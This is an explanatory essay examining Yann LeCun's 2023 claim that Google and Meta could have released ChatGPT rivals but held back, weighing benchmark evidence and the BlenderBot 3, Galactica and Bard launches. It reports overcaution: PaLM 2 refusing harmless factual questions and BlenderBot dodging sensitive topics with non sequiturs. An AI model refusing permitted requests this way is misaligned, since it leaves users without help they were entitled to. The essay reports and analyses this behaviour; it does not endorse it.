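# LeCun's claim that Google and Meta held back chatbots because they had more to lose

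## What LeCun said in January 2023 and what it implies

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) recounts the scramble this set off among technology companies. About seven weeks after the release, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that ChatGPT contained little new science. He added that Google and Meta did not offer a similar system because they had a lot to lose.

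LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and founded Facebook's AI research lab, FAIR, in 2013. He has since left the company. Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, relayed a November 2025 Financial Times report that he was leaving after 12 years to start his own firm, and by January 2026 Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) called Meta his former employer. LeCun doubts that language models will ever reason and plan at a human level, as Fortune (2025) noted. His doubt applies to all language models, including Meta's, which is one reason not to read his remarks on ChatGPT as plain rivalry.

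A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which lets it generate text too. After this training alone it is a base model, which continues whatever a user types but has not been tuned to follow instructions or converse. Willison (2023) quotes a developer of Galactica, Meta's model for scientific writing, who regretted "releasing demo of a base model without checks". Galactica was released as a public demo, an experimental version that anyone can try. ChatGPT had also been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes it toward the kind they prefer. RLHF does not stop fabrications, the false statements that a model presents as fact (often called hallucinations). Google and Meta are incumbents here, meaning established companies with products, users and revenue to protect.

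### From the forum to Cannes

LeCun first made the remarks in the week before 23 January 2023, speaking on Zoom to a small group of reporters and executives. Collective[i], which sells AI software for sales teams, hosted the forum. Cade Metz of The New York Times asked whether the public would ever identify FAIR with breakthroughs as it did OpenAI. LeCun said yes, and mentioned image tools that could help small shops design their Facebook advertisements, but he also disputed the comparison with OpenAI.

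ZDNet published his answer on 23 January under the headline *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*. The full sentence was "In terms of underlying techniques, ChatGPT is not particularly innovative." He called the program "well put together" and likened it to IBM's Watson, which competed on the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, and to the self-driving car that won a US defence agency's race in 2005. He said the car was very well engineered but not new science. He added that, besides Google and Meta, "half a dozen startups" had very similar technology.

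His evidence was that ChatGPT built on earlier work by others. Google had invented the Transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. Bengio had built a neural language model about twenty years earlier. LeCun credited RLHF to DeepMind, Google's AI lab, though The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT "not particularly innovative"* pointed out that OpenAI had been using the method before ChatGPT.

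At another point in the talk, without prompting from Metz, LeCun raised the question of why there were no similar systems from Google and Meta. He answered with a laugh that both had "a lot to lose by putting out systems that make stuff up".

Over the next few days, he elaborated on Twitter. On 22 January, he wrote that language models were fine as writing assistants but bad as search engines, and that RLHF "merely mitigates the most frequent mistakes" (post reproduced in Digital Trends, *The AI expert at Meta has some harsh criticism of ChatGPT*). Two days later, he clarified, "I'm not criticizing OpenAI's work nor their claims" (quoted in Carpenter, 2023, *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative.’*). He said he was criticizing the public's belief that ChatGPT was far ahead of everyone else.

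LeCun made the argument most fully in a late January post, quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta’s Yann LeCun isn’t buying the AI doomer narrative*. He wrote that when a public demo has major flaws, established companies have "less to gain and more to lose than cash ...". If Google and Meta had released nothing like ChatGPT, he wrote, "it's not because they can't. It's because they won't."

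A Washington Post article by Nitasha Tiku (2023), published on 27 January and also run by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, reported another of LeCun's remarks from the forum. Meta had released its own chatbot, BlenderBot, three months before ChatGPT, and few people cared. LeCun said "the reason it was boring was because it was made safe". He said Meta had been "overly careful about content moderation"; for example, the bot changed the subject if a user brought up religion. On 28 January he recommended the article, saying it "corroborates what I've been posting recently". In February he repeated the argument in a keynote at an AI festival in Cannes. AI Business' *WAICF '23* (2023) paraphrases him as saying that a small company such as OpenAI runs less reputational risk than a large one if its model misbehaves.

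### What the headlines dropped

ZDNet's headline left out "in terms of underlying techniques", and much of the later coverage relied on the shortened version. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s AI chief slams ChatGPT* (2023) said LeCun called the program "basic", a word that does not appear in the remarks ZDNet quoted. NYU Tandon, the engineering school at LeCun's university, kept the qualifier in the text of *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary,'* but spliced separate quotations into one. As a result, LeCun seems to claim that the public sees ChatGPT as unoriginal, which is the reverse of his complaint. Carpenter noted at the time that the headline sounded like sour grapes but that the article was milder.

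The qualifier limits the sentence to methods. A product can be useful in a new way without containing a new method, and LeCun made this point with his examples of Watson and the self-driving car. But in the same answer he told Metz, without that qualifier, that OpenAI was not "an advance compared to the other labs, at all". Readers who concluded that LeCun ranked OpenAI level with its rivals therefore understood him correctly.

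The short versions also left out the words "less to gain", and most retellings mention only the fear of loss. A smaller gain can keep a company out of the market on its own, as the arithmetic below shows.

LeCun's own posts show that he offered Galactica as an example of what Meta had to lose, although the sentence in the Post article about Meta withdrawing it after three days is the reporter's, as is the similar line in the report from Cannes. According to The Decoder, he wrote in January that Galactica produced fewer falsehoods than ChatGPT and that "anti-Meta prejudice" had fuelled the backlash. In February Meta made researchers apply for access to its next model, Llama. Asked why, LeCun replied that the last time Meta gave everyone a language model, Galactica, "people threw vitriol at our face" (VentureBeat, 2023).

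These statements don't quite agree. In his February reply, LeCun described a company that became careful after a bad experience, as his argument requires. In January, however, he also insisted that the Galactica team had taken the demo down on its own, to protect its members' mental health, and that neither management nor the publicity department had interfered. If so, Meta didn't withdraw the demo to guard its reputation, even if the withdrawal later gave it a reason to do so.

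### Two claims and a remark about BlenderBot

"They can, but they won't" contains two claims. The *capability claim* is that Google and Meta had systems comparable to ChatGPT and could have released them. The *motive claim* is that they held back because a flawed chatbot would harm them more than it would harm a startup.

Either claim can be true without the other. A company might have an excellent chatbot but not release it because its chief executive is busy with something else. The New York Times (2023) reported that Mark Zuckerberg had spent all of 2022 turning Meta toward the metaverse, its virtual-reality project. Or a company might fear embarrassment because its chatbot is worse than the competitor's. Its managers would then be honest in citing reputational risk, but the capability claim would still be false.

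The capability claim also has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that the companies shared the techniques behind ChatGPT. Most of what LeCun said at the forum concerns this, and the history he gave supports it. "Not because they can't" is the stronger claim that the companies could have released a finished product as good as ChatGPT. Turning known techniques into a finished product takes the engineering that LeCun himself praised, plus the human ratings used in RLHF. He came close to conceding this in posts reported by The Decoder, where he wrote that if ChatGPT had become better than Galactica, it was because OpenAI had spent two months collecting feedback from millions of users and had paid people to label it. But a company gets that advantage by releasing a product, so an incumbent that starts out level may fall behind by waiting.

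The BlenderBot remark explains why a chatbot that Meta *did* release failed to excite anyone, so it belongs under neither claim and fits awkwardly with "won't". The most charitable way to reconcile the two is that Meta would release a chatbot, but only one far more restrained than ChatGPT.

LeCun was an interested party. Metz was in effect asking about the standing of the lab LeCun had founded, and "we could have, but we were prudent" is a flattering answer. Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?* raised the possibility that he was merely upset about the limelight, then concluded that he had a point. He was also pressing for change inside Meta. About six weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and only days before the forum, he told Zuckerberg that Meta should match OpenAI's technology, according to a person familiar with the meeting cited by The New York Times. This suggests that Meta did not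 already have an equal, but it counts only modestly against the capability claim, because the wording is a newspaper's paraphrase of an anonymous source and "technology" may just mean a product. Fast Company Middle East read the "won't" post as partly a nudge to his superiors, and someone who wants his employer to release more has good reason to say that it lacks only the will. He was an outsider to Google, with no special access to what its teams had built.

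### The motive claim as a decision rule

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a chatbot. Let G be the gain that the release adds to what the company would earn anyway, p the chance of a public failure, such as a fabrication that makes the news, and L the loss if that failure happens. The company should release if

G − pL > 0.

The numbers below are invented, and the units don't matter. The chatbot is equally good in every row, so p is always 0.1.

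| Company | G | L | Value of releasing | Value of staying out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 10 | 20 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 | Release |
| Incumbent, no rival yet | 5 | 200 | 5 − 20 = −15 | 0 | Hold back |
| Incumbent, rival has launched | 5 | 200 | 5 − 20 = −15 | −30 | Release |

In the first two rows, the startup and the incumbent make opposite choices about the same chatbot. A company should release it only if the chance of failure, p, is below G/L, which is 50% for the startup and 2.5% for the incumbent. If RLHF removes only the most frequent mistakes, as LeCun said, no company could get p down to zero in early 2023, and the one with the largest L had the most reason to wait.

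The third row adds a loss of 30 for staying out once a rival has launched, because users and advertisers may leave. Releasing still comes out at −15, but that is better than −30. The incumbent now tolerates a failure rate of up to 17.5%, seven times the old limit, although neither its chatbot nor its exposure to scandal has changed. A sudden rush of releases after ChatGPT would therefore be consistent with the motive claim.

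In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow gave a reason for the incumbent's G to be smaller, now called the replacement effect. A newcomer that introduces a new product gains all the profit from it, while a monopolist gains only the new profit minus the old profit it displaces. Suppose a chatbot would earn 10 for whoever runs it and would draw away searches that now earn Google 5. The startup's gain is then 10 and Google's is 5, as in the table. The effect is easy to see in web search because, as the Post article observed, a single answer takes up space where advertisements would have stood. It is much less obvious for Meta, which sells advertisements next to what people post. Once a rival is drawing away Google's searches, Google loses the old profit whether or not it releases a chatbot, so the replacement effect no longer holds it back.

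A company could decide to wait for several different reasons. The incumbent in the second row holds back because of the size of its potential loss. Even with the startup's gain of 10, its result would be −10. If L were 60, an incumbent with G = 5 would hold back (5 − 6 = −1), but one with G = 10 would release (10 − 6 = 4). In that case the threat to existing revenue decides the matter, and fear for the company's reputation would not be enough on its own. A third company might have no more to lose than the startup but a worse chatbot, so that p is 0.3. With G = 5 and L = 20, it also gets −1. All three companies that hold back could truthfully say that they were worried about the chatbot making things up.

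BlenderBot fits the same rule if a company can make a chatbot safer by making it duller. Suppose heavy moderation cuts the incumbent's p to 0.01 and its G to 3, while L stays at 200. The result is 3 − 0.01 × 200 = 1, so the company releases a chatbot that rarely offends people but interests few of them.

### What evidence could check

If the capability claim is true, systems that existed inside Google and Meta before 30 November 2022 should perform about as well as ChatGPT in a direct comparison. The comparison must be between tuned chatbots, because a match between base models would establish only the weak form of the claim. Both companies should also have released a comparable chatbot within months of deciding to, without first building a better model.

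Testing LeCun's claim about motive requires evidence of why the companies held back their chatbots. The best evidence would be records from before ChatGPT's success, when nobody yet needed an excuse for being late, showing that people rejected a release because a failure would hurt the company. Google executives made statements much like LeCun's, but after ChatGPT launched. The evidence would also have to show that the companies worried more about their reputations than about lost advertising or weak answers. If LeCun is right, they should also have become more willing to release a chatbot after ChatGPT launched, even where their own had not improved. The record on all of this is much fuller for Google than for Meta.

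LeCun's explanation of BlenderBot is the easiest to test, because the public could use the chatbot. If caution made it boring, users should have complained mainly that it dodged their questions. Complaints that it talked nonsense or was offensive would point to a weaker model.

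## Technical comparisons: whether Google and Meta had an equal to ChatGPT

In 2022 Google offered the public only a limited demo of its best chatbot, and OpenAI published no paper on ChatGPT, so outsiders could not directly test whether Google and Meta had an equal to it. Popular Science, which sided with LeCun, cited impressive demonstrations from both companies, including a robot that programs itself, but no measurements. The existing measurements are indirect because some compare older or later models and others compare base models rather than finished chatbots.

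### Where the techniques came from

LeCun listed three main ingredients at the forum, and he was right about two of them. Google invented the Transformer, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all built their language models on it. All three companies also used self-supervised training, in which a network learns by predicting missing or upcoming words. The text supplies the answers, so nobody has to label it. LeCun said he had advocated this approach since before OpenAI existed.

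His third attribution, of RLHF to DeepMind, is only half right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is usually credited with bringing the method to modern neural networks. Of its six authors, three listed DeepMind as their affiliation, two listed OpenAI, and one gave only a private email address. The first author, Paul Christiano, was at OpenAI.

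In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a person watched two clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better one. A second network learned to predict these choices, and the system then learned to behave in ways that network scored highly. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They said their basic approach followed work from 2012 and 2014 by other researchers, so neither company started from nothing.

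None of this involved language. OpenAI did much of the work of applying the method to text, in papers from 2019 and 2020. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI researchers then used the method to make GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, follow instructions. The result, InstructGPT, was the published model closest to ChatGPT. LeCun was right that the techniques behind ChatGPT were publicly known, but by late 2022 OpenAI had spent about three years working on the one that turns a base model into an assistant.

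### Google's Meena and LaMDA

Google had been building chatbots for years. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) presented Meena, a network with 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversation.

To test Meena, paid crowd workers chatted with it about anything they liked for at least 14 turns. For each reply, workers judged whether it made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. The second question was meant to catch evasive chatbots. A trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70% for sense on a fixed set of prompts, but zero for specificity.

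The overall score is the average of the two percentages. Meena scored 72% after training and 79% after the team added a filter and adjusted how it picked its replies. People chatting with each other scored 86%. The next-best chatbots tested, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, both scored 56%.

LaMDA followed two years later. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes models with up to 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena, and 1.56 trillion words of training text. LaMDA drafts several replies, drops those it predicts raters would call unsafe, and ranks the rest by how sensible, specific and interesting it predicts raters would find them. It also checks factual statements with a search tool and can rewrite the reply. In one conversation, it drafted a claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró, whose active years ended before her first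 solo exhibitions. After searching, it replaced the claim with a mention of her background in Japanese flower arrangement and a link. ChatGPT launched without a search tool, so Google's design was ahead in this respect.

Raters judged 92.3% of LaMDA's replies sensible. Of the replies that made claims about the outside world, 73.2% could be traced to a known source. LaMDA scored higher on interestingness than crowd workers who answered the same prompts, but well below them on safety, and on sourcing when the workers could also search. Thoppilan and colleagues warned that this human baseline might be weak, because the workers had little training and no incentive to write good answers.

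OpenAI published no scores for ChatGPT on these criteria, so there is no figure to compare with the 92.3%. The criteria also suit a different kind of product. Google tested the quality of LaMDA's conversation by giving it exchanges of at most three turns and checking whether its next reply fitted. People used OpenAI's models mostly for other things. In a sample of the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent to early versions of InstructGPT, 45.6% were requests for a piece of writing and only 8.4% were chat. A chatbot could do very well on Google's test and still be bad at writing cover letters or working programs.

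LaMDA's training also differed from ChatGPT's, though both relied on human ratings. Google trained LaMDA to predict the ratings, used the predictions to choose among drafts, and trained it further on dialogues that scored well. Unlike OpenAI, Google did not use reinforcement learning. The LaMDA paper shows that Google had a large, carefully tuned chatbot ten months before ChatGPT, which is more than the weak form of the capability claim requires. The paper's tests could not show whether people would have liked LaMDA as much as ChatGPT.

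### OPT-175B and the value of tuning

Meta's position is easier to check because it shared a large base model, OPT-175B, with researchers in 2022. The paper on that model, *OPT*, describes it as comparable to GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI had released two years earlier.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a Stanford study by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), tested OPT-175B against OpenAI's newer models in the month ChatGPT came out. It gave 30 models the same tasks, usually with five worked examples in each prompt. The most accurate was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. It won more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons on accuracy.

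OPT-175B was the most accurate openly available model overall, and on many tasks the best open model came within five points of the best closed one. The gap was much wider on tasks that needed knowledge or reasoning. On reasoning puzzles written in ordinary English, text-davinci-002 scored 65.1%, while the next-best text model, OPT-175B, scored 29.4%. OPT-175B trailed on these tasks even though it was among the best of all 30 models at predicting text, which is what base models are trained to do.

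OpenAI disclosed little about how it built text-davinci-002, so tuning may not explain the whole gap. The results also depended heavily on how the testers phrased the questions. On one multiple-choice test, OPT-175B scored 79.1% with one format and 30.2% with another. HELM also left out Google's strongest models, PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher, though Liang and colleagues expected both to be quite accurate. A model from Anthropic, then a small startup, finished in the top three, which supports LeCun's remark that half a dozen startups had similar technology.

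The InstructGPT experiments come much closer to isolating the effect of tuning, because the models compared differed only in their tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked competing answers to 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second network to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the model on 31,000 more prompts to produce answers that the second network scored highly.

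People preferred the tuned 175-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They also preferred a tuned model with only 1.3 billion parameters to the original, which was more than a hundred times its size. Tuning also cut the fabrication rate from 41% to 21% on tasks where the answer should have used only the text supplied.

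If OPT-175B was about as good as GPT-3, as Meta said, people would presumably have preferred InstructGPT to it roughly as often as they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. This seriously weakens any argument that shared techniques lead to equal products. Users can strongly prefer one company's model because of work done after the initial training, even if both companies used the same kind of network and training text.

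The choice of tuning data mattered too. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN, a collection of language tasks that Google researchers had assembled. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against a common baseline, and the FLAN version won 29.8%. The test favored OpenAI, since the prompts came from its customers and the judges were its contractors. But those prompts were at least samples of what people wanted from such a model.

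Google and Meta could both have done this work. Either could easily have paid forty contractors, and Google had already collected thousands of rated dialogues for LaMDA. Real users' prompts were harder to get. OpenAI's contractors had to write the first instructions themselves, because people rarely sent instructions to the untuned GPT-3. Once OpenAI had put an early tuned model online, its customers supplied the prompts.

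Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech, similarly told the Washington Post in January 2023, in the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, that the technology under ChatGPT was not necessarily better than what Google and Meta had developed. He said OpenAI's real advantage was that it released its models to the public and had been collecting people's feedback on them for two years, such as when a user clicked "thumbs down". In the InstructGPT work, users mainly supplied the prompts and contractors did the rating, but either way OpenAI got the material by having a product in use. Noam Shazeer, who worked on LaMDA at Google before he co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI, told the Post that engagement there rose by more than 30% the first time he applied user feedback. Higher engagement doesn't mean a chatbot is more accurate, but engagement is a large part of what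 made ChatGPT a success.

Riedl's view supports LeCun on technology but weakens his case on products, because every month Google and Meta waited, they missed out on the kind of feedback OpenAI was collecting.

### The first head-to-head votes

Users could compare Google's and OpenAI's chat models directly on Chatbot Arena from May 2023. On this website, a user puts the same question to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer, as the research group LMSYS explained in *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its matches, and one with a 200-point lead about 76%, according to DeepLearning.AI's *chatbot arena compares chatbots side by side*.

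Google's PaLM 2 chat model first appeared in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023), with a rating of 1042 after about 1,800 matches. GPT-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT's model that OpenAI sold to developers, had 1143, so it would be expected to win roughly 64% of voters' comparisons between the two. The gap had barely changed a month later, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023). That update added MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, with answers graded out of ten by OpenAI's GPT-4. The last row of the table comes from an August leaderboard on Hugging Face (2023), a site that hosts AI models and data.

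| Model | What it is | Arena rating | MT-bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | ChatGPT's model, as sold to developers | 1130 | 7.94 |
| Vicuna-13B | LMSYS's tuned version of Meta's LLaMA | 1061 | 6.39 |
| PaLM 2 chat | Google's chat model, as sold to developers | 1038 | 6.40 |
| LLaMA-13B | Meta's base model | 826 | 2.61 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | Meta's own tuned model | – | 6.86 |

Part of Google's deficit came from caution. LMSYS roughly estimated that PaLM 2 lost 20.9% of its matches because it refused to answer. It turned down harmless factual questions and requests to imitate a computer terminal. LMSYS pointed out that casual voters penalize a refusal more than a subtle error, which makes the votes somewhat unfair to a careful chatbot. But PaLM 2 also came 16th of 17 in non-English conversations, and it failed simple reasoning questions, which fear of embarrassment doesn't explain.

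The two 13B rows show how much tuning could improve a Meta model. Vicuna-13B is LLaMA-13B with further training on conversations, mostly with ChatGPT, that users had shared. It rated 235 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 79% of matches. Meta's base model was evidently good enough to support a decent chatbot, but outsiders built this one, using the output of a product that OpenAI had released. In August, Meta's own tuned model still scored below both GPT-3.5-turbo and a larger Vicuna, which scored 7.12 on MT-bench. The MT-bench scores call for some caution, since LMSYS warned that a model acting as judge may favour answers like its own.

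If Google had had ChatGPT's equal in November 2022, it should have been able to offer something at least as good by May 2023, when the work was far more urgent. The model it offered in May was worse, which counts against the strong form of the capability claim but does not settle the matter. Google may have kept a better chatbot to itself, because of cost or because of the same caution that produced the model's many refusals. OpenAI had also benefited from six months of mass use by then, so part of the gap could have opened after ChatGPT's launch.

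### Where Google and Meta stand now

Google has long since caught up. Its Gemini 4 is among the strongest models the public can use. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a 2026 message to staff, Pichai and Hassabis said the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users.

Google's later success in building Gemini is weak evidence that it had the ability all along. A company with its money, chips and researchers was likely to build a strong chatbot eventually, whether it had started level with OpenAI or a year behind. Google also ran two separate AI labs in 2022, Google Brain and DeepMind, and merged them only after ChatGPT's release. Demis Hassabis, who led the merged lab, said in an interview that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two leading projects at once (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*).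 Pooling talent and computing power would have helped Google from either starting point. Gemini's user count is even weaker evidence, because Google can put Gemini in front of everyone who has an Android phone.

Meta's later record has been worse than Google's. By mid-2025, its Llama 4 models had disappointed, critics were accusing it of gaming a leaderboard, and Zuckerberg was offering researchers hundreds of millions of dollars to join a new lab, according to Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*. Stratechery saw the hiring as Zuckerberg's implicit admission that he had a problem, as Meta's models were falling behind. If Gemini's success is evidence that Google was level with OpenAI in 2022, then by the same reasoning Llama 4's failure is evidence that Meta was not, and LeCun made the same claim about both companies.

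## Public releases: what happened when people tried the chatbots

Meta put two language models online in the four months before ChatGPT came out, and Google announced its chatbot Bard about ten weeks afterward. All three embarrassed their companies, so they are the best available evidence of what a large company risked by showing its chatbot to the public.

### BlenderBot 3

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Its developers tuned OPT-175B, Meta's base model, on collections of conversations and questions, and added internet search and a long-term memory (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022).

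Most of the safety measures were added on top of the model. A second network, trained to recognise unsafe messages, checked both the user's messages and BlenderBot's planned replies. A keyword list provided another check, and the chatbot had canned answers for self-harm and for medical topics such as covid. If a check flagged a message, BlenderBot answered with a non sequitur. Meta AI (2022) admitted in the launch announcement that avoiding sensitive topics could make replies seem off-topic or less engaging, but said that safety was worth this in the short term. Meta had therefore predicted the effect before LeCun used it to explain BlenderBot's dullness.

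Even so, false and offensive replies got past the checks. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that within days a Wall Street Journal reporter had posted replies in which BlenderBot called Donald Trump the current president and repeated a stereotype about rich Jews. Bloomberg News' *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) reported similar claims. According to *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* (Meyer, 2022), the chatbot also told people that it was a Christian and a plumber, and its descriptions of Mark Zuckerberg ranged from "a good businessman" to "too creepy and manipulative". The Jewish Star reported that when the news agency JNS tried the chatbot, many of the answers were incomprehensible.

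Meta left the demo up. Joelle Pineau, who ran its fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies painful but said that researchers needed public demos to build better systems. Users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages, or about 290, as inappropriate. So few messages led to headlines around the world, which supports LeCun's view that a large company suffers heavily for rare failures. But Meta kept collecting data despite the bad publicity.

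Those data allow a rough test of LeCun's explanation. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed about 227,000 conversations from the first three and a half months and paid crowd workers to judge a sample of the replies. They counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety network flagged more than 5% of its messages.

| Verdict on BlenderBot's replies | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
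|---|---|---|
| Good | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Off topic, or ignored the last message | 7.5% | 10.8% |
| Nonsensical | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| Repetitive | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Inappropriate | 0.6% | 2.4% |

BlenderBot often seems to have gone off topic even when its safety filters had not changed the subject. Off-topic replies were only about 44% more common in adversarial conversations, and nonsense rose by almost the same proportion. If deliberate changes of subject had caused most of the off-topic replies, the increase should have been much larger, because the safety network raised many more flags in those conversations. The test is crude, because the workers could not mark a reply as boring and may have rated some polite evasions as good.

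One user put the same three requests to BlenderBot and ChatGPT in early 2023. BlenderBot refused to write a poem, answered nonsensically when asked whether it liked string cheese, and replied oddly when asked how to sort a list in the programming language Python. ChatGPT handled all three. Differences in tuning explain these failures better than caution does, because none of the requests is sensitive. Meta had tuned BlenderBot for conversation, while OpenAI had tuned its models to carry out instructions.

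BlenderBot did compare well on questions about recent news, which suited it because it had a search engine. Shuster and colleagues put such questions to it and to text-davinci-002, OpenAI's instruction-tuned model. Judges found the two equally interesting and about equally truthful. They found BlenderBot's answer more up to date in 82% of comparisons, but OpenAI's more sensible in 57%. OpenAI's model more often evaded the question by saying that it had heard nothing about the topic lately.

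Safety measures probably made BlenderBot duller on religion and politics, but they don't explain its nonsense or the failed requests, which are better reasons for people to have lost interest. Meta was also able to make the chatbot both safer and better. After Xu and colleagues trained a new version on the public's conversations and feedback, crowd workers rated 94.4% of its replies as good, compared with 85.3% for the original, and it gave safer replies in difficult conversations.

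### Galactica

Meta released Galactica on 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (*Galactica*, 2022) trained the model on 106 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers. Most of the rest came from computer code and reference works. The researchers marked citations in the text with special symbols so that the model could learn to suggest a reference where one belonged.

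Galactica did well on scientific tests. It scored 68.2% on recalling equations, against 49.0% for the latest GPT-3, and 20.4% on a set of mathematics problems, against 8.8% for PaLM, Google's much larger model. Meta told the public that Galactica could summarise papers, solve mathematics problems and write encyclopedia articles.

Scientists soon showed that Galactica also made up papers and attributed them to real authors. It wrote about the history of bears in space as readily as about proteins, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted by the statistician Andrew Gelman in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism*. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, wrote in a Twitter thread quoted by Vice that the output was wrong or biased but "sounded right and authoritative". He feared an era of "deep scientific fakes".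 Academics writing for The Conversation asked Galactica about their own fields and found that it used the right terms but mixed up related algorithms. They argued that a summary is useless as an explanation if only an expert can tell whether it is correct.

On launch day, LeCun tweeted that Galactica would turn a typed text into a paper with references and formulas. Meta took the demo down after three days, and LeCun tweeted that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" In comments under Gelman's post, he described Galactica more modestly, as a super predictive keyboard. He complained that critics had typed in prompts such as "eating crushed glass" and blamed the tool for the result. He compared this to banning kitchen knives because people can stab with them. Gelman answered that Meta had asked the public to look for weaknesses, and that such prompts were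 a way of finding them.

Ross Taylor, the first author, later took much of the blame. In the statement Willison reproduced, he expressed regret over the unchecked base model and said that his team of eight, far smaller than other teams building such models, had been overstretched. The team had hoped that four disclaimers about fabrications would be enough, and wanted to learn what scientists would ask so that it could then tune the model, possibly with RLHF, much as OpenAI had done with its customers' prompts.

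Taylor told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that language models were not a priority at Meta, and that the team released an early demo to catch up with OpenAI, knowing that people might not be ready for it, especially under Meta's name. The team had also raised the model's temperature for the demo, which made its word choices more varied. The text read better, but the citations became less accurate. A filter for offensive words caused a second round of complaints. Vice reported that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing.

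Pineau told VentureBeat a year later that Meta had "probably misjudged" what people would expect. She said Meta had given a research project a low-key release and the public took it for a product. That account is hard to reconcile with Meta's list of what Galactica could do, or with LeCun's tweet. She also said Meta should have published guidance on responsible use.

LeCun said that the team itself withdrew the demo, while Pineau said that Meta acted to keep people from being misled into using Galactica. Taylor, the lead author, told Lambert that the true reasons would astonish people, but that he was not sure he could discuss them. Because his remark suggests that the full story has not been told, the withdrawal is not strong evidence that Meta feared for its reputation.

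Taylor thought the public reacted badly to Galactica at least partly because it came from Meta. He doubted that a better model or RLHF would have saved the demo, because people still associated the company with the 2016 US election, and he said the revolution in language models was "never going to start at a big tech company". ChatGPT also made things up, and people loved it, but it was tuned for conversation and OpenAI did not sell it as a scientific authority. Black and the academics at The Conversation objected to fluent falsehoods in science, an objection that would apply to any company's model. The mistakes in the launch are well documented, while the evidence that Meta's name hurt Galactica comes mainly from people who worked there. Meta's name may well have made the reaction worse, but critics had plenty of other reasons to object to Galactica.

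Galactica's reception could have made Meta more careful from mid-November 2022, as LeCun said it did, but it cannot explain why Meta had no rival to ChatGPT before then. In the preceding months, Meta's researchers had released one flawed chatbot, kept it online through a scandal, and then released a riskier demo. Taylor did recall that Meta's leadership had earlier opposed his team's plan to host AI models on its website because of the legal risk, but the researchers who wanted to release Galactica evidently faced no such obstacle.

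### Bard and the price of later mistakes

Google announced Bard on Monday 6 February 2023. In a promotional video, someone asked it which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. Bard answered that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken such pictures in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on Wednesday, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that day (Coulter and Bensinger, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*). A Google spokesperson said the error showed the need for rigorous testing, which was starting that week with outside testers.

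The error may not have been the only reason Alphabet's shares fell. Google also held an event that Wednesday that disappointed investors, partly because it gave no details of how or when Bard would become part of search. Microsoft had presented its new Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot, the day before. Alphabet had recently reported a weak quarter, and its shares had risen 15% since the start of the year, so some investors could sell at a profit. KSL's *How much money did Google lose after new Bard AI chatbot error?* reported that the shares fell by about another 4% on Thursday, and said only that the error "likely played a role".

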